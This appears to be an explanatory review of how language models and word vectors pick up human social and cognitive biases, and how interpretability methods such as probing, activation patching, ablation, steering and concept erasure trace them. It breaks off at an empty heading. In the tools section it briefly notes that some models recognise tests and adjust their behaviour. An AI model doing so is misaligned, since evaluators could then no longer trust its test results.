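# Whether AI models reproduce human biases and reasoning errors, and how interpretability reveals them

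## What counts as a human bias in a model, and how researchers look inside

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train it on an enormous body of human writing, and usually then on people's ratings of its answers. The resulting models show many of the prejudices and errors of judgement that psychologists have documented in people. They also show some that people do not have, and in a few cases their bias is the opposite of the human one. To find out where these tendencies come from, researchers can run experiments on a model's answers, much as psychologists do with volunteers. They can also study the numbers the network computes while producing an answer, a field called interpretability.

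### Social bias and cognitive bias

Social bias is a systematic difference in how someone describes or treats people because of their group, such as race or gender. For example, a teacher might hear the same answer from a boy and a girl, but call him "bright" and her "hard-working" in their reports. A model's social bias is explicit if it appears when a user asks directly about a group, and implicit if it appears only in indirect tasks, such as pairing names with words.

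A cognitive bias is a systematic departure from a correct or consistent judgement. One example is anchoring, as when a shopper sees a jacket marked down from £200 to £90 and thinks it cheap, though the crossed-out price has no bearing on what the jacket is worth.

Biases and reasoning errors overlap. Applying a fact about a group's average to any individual member is a reasoning error, and much stereotyping works this way. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) built the fairness tests in *FACT-OR-FAIR* on errors of this sort.

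### Biased compared with what?

The usual standard for social bias is equal treatment, meaning that a model's answer should stay the same when only the group changes. *Fairness Definitions in Language Models Explained* (2024) lists this as counterfactual fairness. For cognitive bias, researchers can often compare the model's answer with a correct one. The probability that it will rain and the probability that it will not must add up to one, so anyone can check a pair of estimates without knowing the weather. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4's estimates fail checks of this kind in systematic ways. Real-world frequencies are another standard. For example, researchers can compare the share of engineers who are women in a model's stories with the share in labour statistics.

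These standards can conflict. One measure in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a broad set of tests for language models, counts a model as unbiased if it mentions each group equally often. A model that wrote accurately about nineteenth-century bishops would score badly on that measure because it would mention mostly men.

Huang and colleagues quantified the conflict between accuracy and even treatment of groups. They used 19 US statistics, from unemployment to life expectancy, to ask models two types of question. Factual questions, such as which group has the highest crime rate, have a right answer. The others describe a situation, such as a security guard wondering which of four people is least likely to have shoplifted, and for these the researchers wanted the model's choices to be spread evenly across groups. They proved that no single set of answers can do well on both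 accuracy and evenness. With two groups to choose from, a model that picks the statistically correct one 90% of the time can score at most about 0.47 on their 0-to-1 scale of evenness, and a model that is always correct scores zero. A model can still do well on both types of question by giving the statistic when a user asks for it and ignoring it when the question is about a person. But a researcher who scores one type by the standard meant for the other will find bias, or miss it, because of the scoring method.

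Whether a bias is human-like is a separate question. Opinion surveys have no correct answers, so *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues, 2023) could test only whether rewording a question changes a model's answers the way it changes people's. The human pattern is sometimes in doubt too. *Mimicry Without Understanding* (Yechiam and Tarabeih, 2026) points out that psychologists still dispute whether people, on average, weigh losses more heavily than gains.

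### How developers make an assistant

The first stage is pretraining. The network receives a large amount of text, mostly written by people, and predicts the next word or word fragment at each point. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the network's internal settings to make the words that actually came next slightly more probable. The result is a base model, which will continue almost any text but is not yet very good at answering questions.

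Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers first fine-tune it on examples of instructions with good responses, which is called instruction tuning. Then they commonly have human raters compare two answers to the same request and mark the better one. No company can pay people to rate every answer, so developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices and score any answer. Further training pushes the assistant towards answers that score highly. This process is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Through it, the assistant can pick up tastes the raters share, as well as any errors in how the reward model predicts those tastes.

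### Where a human-like bias could come from

The obvious suspect is the text. People write "she" about nurses more often than "he", and a network built to predict their writing will pick that up; researchers found such associations in word vectors, lists of numbers computed from text alone, years before chatbots were in public use. The direct test is to change the text and train again. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, set out a procedure:

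1. Choose test items on which the model shows the bias.
2. Find the training documents that plausibly feed it.
3. Edit those documents, restart training from a copy of the model saved just before it reached them, and compare the new model with the original.

Swapping the gender of pronouns in documents that mention stereotyped jobs reduced gender bias, but the results show that these documents were not its only cause.

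Models can copy a stated preference even when it says nothing about what people actually like. Yechiam and Tarabeih told GPT-4o and the open model Qwen 2.5 that people prefer 12 units of one invented currency to 11 units of another with the same value. This is no evidence that people like the first currency more, since 12 is more than 11, yet the models then favoured it in their own choices. In a further study, the models received the abstract of a scientific paper on loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more than gains. Their choices were more loss-averse when the paper reported a stronger effect, even though the papers treat loss aversion as a bias. The prompt told the models to use only the information provided, which makes this result less surprising. In both studies the text was in the prompt, so they are at best indirect evidence about what happens in training.

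If the bias came from the raters instead, it should be weak or absent in the base model, grow when training on ratings begins, and be visible in the raters' own comparisons. People tend to forget the last condition. Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, name biased raters as one root cause of cognitive bias in models, alongside pretraining data and network architecture. *CogBias* (2026) classes the preferences for agreeable answers, long answers and options listed first as artefacts of training, arguing that models learn whatever scored well. Both could be right about different cases. The assistant may have learned a preference that raters actually hold, or the reward model may have scored agreeable answers too highly. Researchers need the raters' data to tell which happened.

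A change in bias during post-training also doesn't show, by itself, that the raters caused it. In *Instructed to Bias*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023) found stronger cognitive biases in instruction-tuned models, and instruction tuning doesn't have to involve ratings. A later experiment, *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), separated the effects of the two stages and found that pretraining played the larger role.

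Other errors come from the training method. Ku and colleagues recount that when GPT-4 counted the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 and 17% of the time if it was 29, presumably because 30 appears more often in writing. A person's counting would be unlikely to show this pattern. To test whether the training method causes a bias, researchers would hold the data fixed, change the training objective or the architecture, and see whether the bias goes away.

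The remaining possibility is that the task itself produces the error, so any learner would make it. People who memorise a list of words recall the beginning and end best. Language models similarly do worse on material in the middle of long documents. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle*, trained language models from scratch on lists of 64 randomly drawn nouns, so the training data contained no human memory errors to copy. Models that had to recall only the last few items favoured the end of the list, while those that had to recall everything started from the beginning. Versions of GPT-2 trained on both tasks at once produced the U-shaped recall curve seen in people.

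So the curve can be explained without copying, though architecture also contributed. T5, whose encoder reads the whole list in both directions, learned to recall lists without favoring the beginning. The end-of-list effect therefore seems to come from the task, while the beginning-of-list effect seems to require both the task and a network that processes text from left to right.

In *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026) dispute the common claim that models merely mirror their data. They point out that biases in models are often larger than those in the data or in people, and that some, such as a preference for text written by other models, are unlikely to come from the data. The biases that are unlikely to come from the data are good evidence against plain copying. The larger biases are weaker evidence, because a model that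 copies its data can still exaggerate a bias through the way it chooses words. If 70% of the nurses in the text are "she", and the model always outputs the most likely word, it will write "she" every time. Marin-Llobet and colleagues also ask companies to release copies of their models from successive training stages. Without these, outsiders are unlikely to be able to separate the effects of pretraining from those of post-training in a commercial system.

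### Why a matching error is weak evidence of a matching cause

*Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* (2024) warns against inferring a human mechanism from a human-looking result, since a digital clock and a mechanical clock show the same time by different means. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) calls this inference the ascription fallacy.

Similarities to human behavior are especially hard to interpret in language models. In the experiments behind *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025), people and models had to work out a hidden rule, such as "blue or a triangle", from feedback on their guesses. The models' pattern of right and wrong answers resembled the human one, which some cognitive scientists took as a sign of similar computations. But Jake Russin, a Brown University researcher who was not involved in the study,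 said in The Brown Daily Herald's *LLM reasoning has striking similarities with human cognition, Brown researchers find* that the match might reflect principles that people and networks share, or arise "merely because the model has learned to imitate humans". A more detailed match would not settle the question, because a network that predicts human text well enough will reproduce those details too.

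A model that reacts to any change in a question will sometimes shift in the same direction as people by chance, so it helps to also test changes that don't affect people. Tjuatja and colleagues tested nine models, now several generations old, on five kinds of rewording that sway people who answer surveys. As a control, they added typos and scrambled letters, which don't affect people's answers. No model followed the human pattern on all five kinds of rewording, and the control changed every model's answers. Llama 2 70B came closest to the human pattern, but the control still shifted its answers significantly on three of the five question types.

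### The tools, from outside to inside

Paired prompts are the simplest tool and need no access to the network's internals. A researcher writes two prompts that differ only in a name or a group word and compares the answers over many such pairs. A consistent difference shows that the changed word affected the answer, but not which of the word's associations mattered (a first name can hint at age and class as well as race) or how the model got from the word to the answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability, that two models with identical answers may reach them by quite different computations, and that some models can recognise a test and adjust their behaviour to it.

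The other tools work on activations, the numbers a network computes internally while it processes an input. Each layer computes a list of these numbers for every word, often thousands long. Researchers can picture the list as a point in a space with that many dimensions, and they often find that a concept varies along a direction in this space. For example, moving the point one way makes it more "female" and moving it the other way makes it more "male". Barez and colleagues treat the idea that concepts vary along directions as a hypothesis that holds in some settings and fails in others.

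A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a property of the input from the model's activations, such as whether a sentence is about a woman or a man. If the probe does well on new sentences, that shows only that the activations contain the information. The information may be left over from earlier processing, and later layers may never use it. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) discusses the further risk that a complicated probe may infer features that the network does not use. One precaution is to train the same probe on randomly assigned labels and see how much better it does on the real ones. A failed probe does not prove that the information is absent, because it may be in a form too complex for the probe to read.

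To show that a network uses some information, researchers have to change the activations and see what happens to the output.

In activation patching, a researcher runs the network on two prompts, then repeats one of the runs with some activations replaced by those from the other. A component's effect is the output score in the normal run minus the score in the patched run. *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias* (2023) applies this method to GPT-2, which tends to continue "The nurse said that" with "she". The replacement activations come from "The man said that". If patching one component makes "she" much less likely, that component carries information that affects the pronoun. However, "man" is male by definition, while "nurse" is female only by stereotype, so the component may handle gender in general rather than only this stereotype.

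Ablation removes a component, feature or direction from a model to test what depends on it. If the bias shrinks, the removed part was contributing to it, provided the removal did not damage something else. If the bias does not change, the model may still have been using that part, because networks often hold the same information in several places.

In steering, researchers add a direction to a model's activations, or subtract it, to change the model's behaviour. If steering along a "gender" direction reliably changes which pronoun the model uses, that is evidence that the direction influences the choice.

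### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose a layer had only two numbers per word. Two sentences about women give the activations (3, 2) and (5, 4), and two sentences about men give (1, 3) and (3, 1). The averages are (4, 3) for women and (2, 2) for men. Subtracting one from the other gives the difference-of-means direction:

v = mean(women) − mean(men) = (4, 3) − (2, 2) = (2, 1)

A new sentence about a nurse, with no pronoun in it, produces the activation h = (3, 4). We can use v as a probe by taking the dot product of h and v, which measures where the sentence falls along v. Multiplying the matching entries and adding them up gives h·v = 3×2 + 4×1 = 10. The same calculation gives 11 for the women's average and 6 for the men's, so the nurse sentence is near the women's end.

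To ablate the direction, subtract the part of h that lies along it. This is the projection formula:

h′ = h − (h·v / v·v) v = (3, 4) − (10/5)(2, 1) = (−1, 2)

The dot product of h′ with v is −2 + 2 = 0, so a probe that reads along v no longer detects anything. If the network now writes "she" less often than before, it was using that direction to choose the pronoun. If not, either the network didn't use the information the probe found to choose the pronoun, or it also stored that information elsewhere.

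To steer, add the direction back with a chosen strength α:

h″ = h′ + αv

Setting α = 1 gives (1, 3), whose dot product with v is 5, close to the men's average. Setting α = 2 gives the original (3, 4). Setting α = 3 gives (5, 5), whose dot product with v is 15, well beyond the women's average.

In this example, removing the direction entirely sets the activation along it to zero, which isn't neutral because it is below both groups' averages, even the men's average of 6. A researcher who wants the midpoint has to set it to 8.5. For similar reasons, some researchers replace activations with an average instead of zero.

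In practice, researchers compute directions from many more examples. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) describes how they first steered models by subtracting the activations for one prompt from those for a contrasting prompt, such as "Love" and "Hate", and later got more robust results by averaging over many examples. But Barez and colleagues warn that a direction found on one kind of text may fail on another, and that adding it can disturb several features at once or produce the wanted behaviour in an unintended way. Successful steering is evidence that a direction has a causal influence on the output, but it does not show how the network normally arrives at its answer.

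### Finding features without naming them first

Unlike probes and difference-of-means directions, a sparse autoencoder does not require researchers to decide in advance what to look for. It is a second network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a learned set, which is usually far larger than the number of dimensions in the activation. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises switching on many features at once. Researchers or other language models then label each feature based on the texts that activate it most strongly, using labels such as "nursing" or "female names".

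A feature's label is a guess until someone tests it. Barez and colleagues describe features that duplicate one another, general features that fail to fire on some inputs because a more specific feature covers them, and sets of features that change when the same training starts from different random numbers. Like a successful probe, a feature labelled "gender" that is active during a biased answer doesn't show that the answer depends on it. Researchers still have to ablate the feature or steer with it to find out.

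All of these tools except paired prompts require the network's activations, which the companies behind many of the leading models do not share with outsiders. Most of what independent researchers know about bias inside models therefore comes from models whose weights anyone can download.

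## Gender and race associations in word vectors

In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues released word2vec, a program that processes a large body of text and produces a list of numbers, usually a few hundred, for each word. This list is called a word vector, or word embedding, and words with related meanings get similar lists. Companies were using word vectors widely before anyone found stereotypes in them.

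Word vectors are much simpler than chatbots, and they are trained without human raters or examples of good answers. A stereotype in them therefore has few possible sources other than the training text.

### How a word gets its numbers

A network can learn word vectors by filling gaps in sentences. *Speciesism in everyday language* gives the example "please put the ____ on the table", where the network has to predict "knife" from the words around it. After each guess, an algorithm adjusts the vectors to make the right word more probable. "Fork" fits many of the same gaps, so it ends up with a similar vector.

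GloVe, a method from 2014, starts by counting. For every pair of words i and j, it records X_ij, a weighted count of how often j appears near i. It then looks for vectors that satisfy, as nearly as possible,

w_i · u_j + b_i + c_j ≈ log X_ij

Here w_i is the vector for word i, u_j is a second vector that represents j as a neighbour, and b_i and c_j are adjustable constants for each word. A few hundred numbers can't store exactly how often a word appears near every other word, so the fit compresses the counts by giving similar vectors to words with similar neighbours.

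Neither method separates a word's meaning from what people tend to say around it. If "nurse" often appears near the same words as "she" and "her" do, its vector moves towards theirs.

Gender associations in word vectors depend on more than how often two words appear together. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) point out in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* that "male nurse" is several times more common in text than "female nurse", because writers tend not to mention a nurse's gender when it is the expected one. Counting these pairs alone would associate nursing with men. The vector for "nurse" is still closer to "woman", because it depends on all the words that appear near "nurse" and on the words that appear near those.

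### A test borrowed from psychology

Psychologists measure implicit bias in people with the Implicit Association Test (IAT). Participants sort words into categories as fast as they can, and most are faster when flowers and pleasant words share a response key than when insects and pleasant words do. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, adapted this test to word vectors. Their Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) replaces reaction time with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

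The test needs two sets of target words, X and Y (say, male and female names), and two sets of attribute words, A and B (say, career and family words). The association of a single word w is

s(w, A, B) = mean cos(w, a) over A − mean cos(w, b) over B

and the effect size is

d = [mean s(x, A, B) over X − mean s(y, A, B) over Y] / standard deviation of s over all the target words

Suppose four names had these invented cosines:

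| Name | Mean cosine with career words | Mean cosine with family words | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| John | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Paul | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| Amy | 0.20 | 0.26 | −0.06 |
| Lisa | 0.22 | 0.24 | −0.02 |

The male names' scores average 0.08 and the female names' scores average −0.04, a difference of 0.12. The standard deviation of the four scores is about 0.073, so the effect size d is 0.12/0.073, or about 1.6. To get a p-value, researchers divide the names into two equal groups in other ways and count how often the difference is larger than the original.

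Dividing by the standard deviation means that d cannot exceed 2 and that it measures how cleanly the two groups separate, not how strong the associations are. If all four scores were a tenth as large, d would still be 1.6. It would also be 1.6 if every name were 0.2 closer to the family words, although the male names would then lean towards family too. *ML-EAT* (2024) proposes a version of the test that reports more than d alone.

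Caliskan and colleagues applied the test to ready-made GloVe vectors, which GloVe's developers had computed from 840 billion words of web text. They took their word lists from the psychological studies they wanted to match. These are some of the effect sizes:

| Comparison | People (IAT) | Word vectors (WEAT) |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers or insects with pleasant or unpleasant words | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| Instruments or weapons with pleasant or unpleasant words | 1.66 | 1.53 |
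| European American or African American names with pleasant or unpleasant words | 1.17 | 1.41 |
| Male or female names with career or family words | 0.72 | 1.81 |
| Maths or arts with male or female words | 0.82 | 1.06 |
| Science or arts with male or female words | 1.47 | 1.24 |

In every row, the vectors' associations run in the same direction as people's. The career figures, 1.81 for the vectors and 0.72 for people, can't be compared directly because the first is divided by variation among words and the second by variation among people. The larger number therefore doesn't show that the vectors exaggerate the human bias. Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) explain in the first draft of the paper that the vectors give something like the average association of everyone who wrote the text and don't show how those writers differed.

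For the race comparison, the researchers dropped African American names from the original IAT that were too rare in the web text, along with an equal number of European American names. They also tested the names from a field experiment by the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan, in which otherwise identical résumés drew 50% more interview offers when they carried European American names. In the vectors, the European American names from that experiment were also closer to pleasant words (d = 1.50 with one list of pleasant and unpleasant words and 1.28 with another). This is consistent with the names' associations influencing employers, but vectors computed from web pages cannot show what employers were thinking.

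Caliskan and colleagues reproduced every human result they tried to, which is impressive even though they chose only tests that measured widely shared attitudes and had published word lists. The size of the effects is less certain. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) cites a 2019 proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues that WEAT systematically overestimates bias.

### Occupations in the vectors and in the labour force

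If the vector for "nurse" is close to the vector for "woman", that could reflect prejudice or the fact that most nurses are women. Caliskan and colleagues compared the gender association of 50 occupation words with the share of women in each job in 2015 US statistics and found a correlation of 0.90. For first names used by both sexes, the correlation with census figures was 0.84.

So the vectors contain a good deal of accurate information about who does which job, but employment figures alone can't explain their bias. In *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes*, Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2018) used crowd workers' ratings of how stereotypically male or female each occupation is. They used the share of women in each job to predict its gender association in the vectors and, separately, its rating. The errors in the two sets of predictions correlated at 0.81.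 When the vectors make a job more female than the employment figures predict, people's stereotypes usually do the same.

### The gender direction and its removal

Bolukbasi and colleagues studied word2vec vectors computed from Google News articles. Earlier researchers had noticed that arithmetic on such vectors solves analogies, because the difference between the vectors for "man" and "woman" is roughly the same as the difference between those for "king" and "queen". The same arithmetic completed "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker".

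The analogy "man is to computer programmer as woman is to homemaker" became the most famous example of bias in word vectors, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. The standard method excludes words in the question from the possible answers, because they would often rank first, so it could not have returned "computer programmer" for the woman. Better evidence came from measuring where occupations fall between "she" and "he". These positions correlated at 0.51 with crowd workers' ratings of how stereotyped the jobs are.

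To find a direction for gender in general, the researchers took ten pairs such as she and he, woman and man, and daughter and son, and subtracted one vector from the other in each pair. A single direction, g, accounted for most of the variation in these differences. They then edited the vectors in two steps:

1. Neutralise. For every word that is not gendered by definition, subtract the part that lies along g, using the projection from the two-dimensional example in the previous section, and rescale the result to length 1.
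2. Equalise. Adjust pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that they differ only along g. A neutral word such as "babysit" is then equally close to both.

The edit reduced the share of stereotyped analogies among the top 150 she–he analogies from 19% to 6%, as judged by a majority of crowd workers. The edited vectors completed "he is to doctor as she is to" with "physician" instead of "nurse", and their score on a standard analogy test stayed at 57.0.

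Bolukbasi and colleagues knew that gender could also affect how neutral words relate to one another. In the original vectors, "receptionist" was much closer to "softball" than to "football", and they estimated that gender accounted for 67% of its similarity to "softball". After the edit, the occupations that leaned most toward "softball" over "football" included "infielder" and "major leaguer", and "receptionist" ranked lower than before. They considered this promising but could not tell how much of the indirect bias the edit had removed.

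### The stereotyped words still cluster

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, measured how much gender information remains in word vectors after they are edited to remove it. They took the 500 most male and 500 most female words according to the original vectors, excluding words that are gendered by definition, and had an algorithm sort the edited vectors into two clusters without gender labels. The clusters matched the words' original gender 92.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% before the edit. A classifier trained on 1,000 such words and tested on 4,000 others recovered the original gender of 88.9% of them, down from 98.3%. For a rival method, which tries to confine gender to a single coordinate during training, the clustering figure was somewhat lower (85.6%) but the classifier figure was higher (96.5%).

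Subtracting the gender direction from a 300-dimensional word vector changes how the word relates to "he" and "she" but leaves most of its similarities to other words unchanged. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

Some of this clustering would exist without any sexism. The most female words in the test included "bra" and "breastfeeding", and the most male included "rookie" and "training_camp". Any useful set of vectors would separate these words by topic, so the high scores overstate how much prejudice remained. The clustering still contradicts the claim that the edit removed gender, and its cause may not matter in practice. Gonen and Goldberg worried that a résumé classifier with no access to an applicant's gender could still learn from past decisions to favour words that men use more.

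### What concept erasure can guarantee

Later methods dropped the hand-picked direction and aimed for a stricter standard called linear guardedness, which means that no linear classifier can recover the concept from the edited vectors. *Null It Out* (2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP). A researcher trains a linear classifier to predict gender, removes the direction it relies on, trains a new classifier on what remains, and repeats until the classifiers do little better than chance. One round is often not enough because several directions can each carry part of the information.

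*Shielded Representations* (2023) notes that each projection shrinks the vectors, and enough projections would reduce them all to zero. Repeating the projection may also be unnecessary. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that removing only the difference between the two groups' averages protected about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed the remaining vectors less.

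The two-dimensional example in the previous section shows why removing one well-chosen direction can be enough. The women's average was (4, 3), the men's was (2, 2), and the difference was v = (2, 1). Removing the component along v from both averages gives the same point, (−0.4, 0.8). Once two groups have the same average, a linear classifier trained in the usual way can do no better with the vector than without it.

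*LEACE* (2023) reaches this state with the smallest possible change to the vectors. If x is a vector, μ the overall average and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how the dimensions vary together, the edit is

r(x) = x − Σ^(1/2) P Σ^(+1/2) (x − μ)

Read from right to left, the formula centres the vector, rescales the space so that every direction varies equally, and uses the projection P to pick out the part that varies with gender. It then undoes the rescaling and subtracts the result from the original vector. With two groups, P projects onto at most one direction.

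When every item's gender label is known, an even smaller edit is enough. It shifts each group's vectors so that their average matches the overall average. In the example, with equal numbers of women and men, that means subtracting (1, 0.5) from every woman's vector and adding it to every man's.

This is an advance on choosing ten word pairs because the researcher can prove what the edit achieves. But the proof covers only linear classifiers, and Gonen and Goldberg used a non-linear one. Two groups with the same average can still differ in spread or shape. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) adds that even a linear score may rank members of one group above members of the other better than chance. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* also questions whether INLP removes subtler forms of bias, because most of its effects appeared after linear classifiers could no longer detect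 gender. INLP did get better WEAT scores than the single projection, so whether it removes subtler bias remains somewhat uncertain.

### Vectors from nine decades of American English

If the associations come from text, text from different periods should produce different associations. Garg and colleagues tested this with nine sets of vectors, one for each decade from the 1910s to the 1990s, computed from American books and other historical texts. They compared the gender associations of occupations in each decade with census figures.

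The scores correlated with the share of women in each job in every decade. A given score also corresponded to roughly the same share of women across decades. One formula for all the decades explained 24% of the variation, and allowing for differences between decades raised that only to 30%. Occupation words were, on average, more strongly associated with men throughout, but the gap shrank from the 1950s to the 1990s as more women entered these jobs.

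The gender associations of adjectives also changed. The largest change from one decade to the next was between the 1960s and the 1970s, at the height of the women's movement. Words for competence, such as "logical", slowly became more associated with women after 1960, while words for physical appearance showed no significant trend. "Hysterical" was among the five adjectives most associated with women in the 1920s, but was no longer in the top hundred by the 1990s.

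To measure ethnic stereotypes, the researchers used surnames. The adjectives closest to Asian surnames in the 1910s included "barbaric", "monstrous" and "cruel", and by the 1990s they included "passive", "inhibited" and "sensitive". In surveys from 1933 and 1969, Princeton students said which traits applied to Chinese people. Changes in their answers predicted 47% of the variation in how the vectors changed.

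The learning algorithm was the same for every decade, so it probably did not produce these changes over time by itself. The evidence is still correlational. The match with the student surveys rests on few adjectives, and books from 1910 may not reflect what most people thought at the time. The surname method also fails for Black Americans, who share many common surnames with white Americans, so these results do not explain the race finding of Caliskan and colleagues.

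### Tracing the bias to newspaper articles

A stronger test is to remove text and see whether the bias goes with it. Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, defined the contribution of a document p as

Δ_p B = B(w) − B(w̃)

where B is a measure of bias such as the WEAT effect size, w is the set of vectors learned from all the text, and w̃ is the set learned without p. They applied this to 20 years of *New York Times* articles, using the test that pairs science and arts with male and female words.

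Retraining once for every article would take far too long, so the researchers estimated how removing each article would move the vectors of the test words. They checked these estimates by removing batches of articles and retraining. The estimates matched the real changes almost perfectly (r² of at least 0.985).

The articles that raised the bias most were largely predictable. They included obituaries of male scientists and a report headed "60 New Members Elected to Academy of Sciences", whose list was almost all men. "For Women in Astronomy, a Glass Ceiling in the Sky" was among those that lowered it. Some of the most influential articles contained only synonyms for the test's science and arts words, so a search for the words themselves would have missed these articles.

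Brunet and colleagues then removed the 10,000 articles that contributed most to the bias, less than 1% of the total. They had chosen the articles using GloVe, but removing them also reduced the bias in word2vec, where the effect size fell from 1.35 to 0.11 with no significant loss in performance on analogies. Across all their experiments, which also covered a Wikipedia corpus and a test with weapons and musical instruments, 38 of 40 targeted removals changed the bias significantly, compared with 2 of 36 random removals.

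The researchers changed the text but not the algorithm, and the measured bias nearly vanished, which is very direct evidence that the bias came from the text. But the change needed was suspiciously small. In GloVe, removing 0.07% of the articles reversed the effect. Brunet and colleagues found that many of the influential articles contained "astronomy" or "hers", the rarest words in their sets. A rare word's vector depends on few articles, and WEAT gives it the same weight as a common one. The score therefore probably fell partly because a few rare words moved, while the broader stereotype remained. Gonen and Goldberg's clustering test would be a good way to check this.

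Brunet and colleagues also did not trace any racial association to documents. The argument that the racial bias came from the text relies on the simplicity of word vectors and on Garg and colleagues' results for other ethnic groups.

### A small language model trained on novels

Word vectors give each word one fixed list of numbers, but a language model computes new activations for every sentence. In *GPT and Prejudice*, Mahran and Simbeck (2025) tried to connect a language model's activations to a body of text small enough to know well. They trained a small GPT-style model on about 7.6 million word fragments from 37 novels by ten women, including Jane Austen, George Eliot and the Brontë sisters. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on each of the model's eight layers and checked which features responded to 665 short prompts labelled with eleven themes, such as "female", "marriage" and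 "wealth".

Gender was among the clearest themes. Across all layers, 121 features responded best to "female" and 74 to "male". The purest features were for "male", while features for "female" often responded to other themes too. In the last layer, marriage was closely tied to society and wealth, and only weakly to love. Mahran and Simbeck think this reflects the novels, in which marriage is often an economic matter.

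That may be right, but some of these ties could come from the prompts. The prompt "His wife", for example, is labeled as marriage, female and male, so a feature that responds to wives will seem to link the three regardless of what the novels contain. The study also has no measure of stereotyping, no second model trained on different books, and no test of leaving out some of the novels. It shows that a small model forms features for the themes of its training text, but it does not trace a bias to that text. For language models, the closest counterpart to the newspaper experiment remains the work of Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, who edited the training documents and trained again.

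## Job stereotypes traced to parts of a language model

When GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, continues the sentence "The nurse said that", it gives "she" a probability of about 22% and "he" about 3%. Nurses can be either gender, so the gap reflects a learned association. Word vectors represent each word as a single list of numbers, so researchers could find such an association by measuring those lists. A language model also starts with a list for each word, but every later layer can strengthen or weaken the association.

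GPT-2 is a transformer, as are nearly all current language models. Each word starts as a vector, called its embedding, and every layer adds to that vector in two steps. First, attention heads bring in information from earlier words, so the vector for "that" can pick up information from an earlier "nurse". Then a feed-forward network, or MLP, processes each word's vector separately. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. If only a few attention heads or MLPs produced the stereotype, developers might be able to remove them without changing the rest of the model.

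### Causal mediation in one sentence

In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) borrowed a method for separating a cause's direct and indirect effects. For example, a drug may act on a disease directly, but it may also give patients headaches, and the aspirin they take for the headaches may affect the disease too, which makes aspirin a mediator. Vig and colleagues treated parts of GPT-2 as mediators between the word "nurse" and the pronoun GPT-2 predicts.

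They measured bias as the probability of the unstereotyped pronoun divided by that of the stereotyped one:

y(nurse) = P(he) / P(she) = 3.1% / 22.4% ≈ 0.14

A value of 1 would mean no preference. Replacing "nurse" with "man" gives

y(man) = 31.5% / 2.4% ≈ 13.1

The total effect of the replacement is the proportional change:

total effect = y(man) / y(nurse) − 1 = 13.1 / 0.14 − 1 ≈ 92.6

Now choose a mediator z, such as one attention head or a group of neurons (here, single numbers in a word's vector). The other two effects each change only one thing:

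direct effect = y(man, with z kept as in the nurse sentence) / y(nurse) − 1

indirect effect = y(nurse, with z set as in the man sentence) / y(nurse) − 1

Suppose that setting z to its "man" values raises the nurse sentence's ratio from 0.14 to 0.70. The indirect effect is then 0.70/0.14 − 1 = 4. Suppose also that the man sentence has a ratio of 12.6 when z keeps its "nurse" values. The direct effect is then 12.6/0.14 − 1 = 89. In this invented example, the two effects add up to 93, close to the total effect. They need not do so in a real network, because its parts can amplify or cancel one another, but Vig and colleagues found that they roughly did in GPT-2.

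### Which parts of GPT-2 carried the bias

Vig and colleagues ran this test on 169 professions in 17 sentence templates, replacing jobs stereotyped as male with "woman". The average total effect was 112 in the smallest standard GPT-2 and 0.12 in an untrained copy with random weights, so training produced nearly all of it. The effect tended to be larger for jobs that people rate as more strongly gendered, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.45.

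The neurons with the largest indirect effects were in the embeddings and the first layer, partly because of how the test works. Swapping the most influential numbers in the embedding of "nurse" for those of "man" is close to swapping the word itself, so it was likely to have a large effect.

The result for attention heads is more informative. The researchers used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", and compared the continuations "was caring", which fits the nurse, and "was screaming", which fits the farmer. They then changed "she" to "he" and measured how much of the effect passed through each head. Changing ten of the 144 heads was enough to match the effect of changing all of them, and the first six that the search selected were in layers 4 and 5 of the model's 12. One of the most influential heads linked the pronoun to the person who fitted the stereotype.

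Ten of the 144 heads can match the effect of the whole set partly because many of the others reduce it. The mechanism is therefore not necessarily as small as ten heads. The effect was also much smaller in these sentences. It was 0.25 on one set and 0.10 on another, compared with 0.07 and 0.05 in the untrained copy. The effect was larger in bigger versions of GPT-2.

### Is the bias in a few places?

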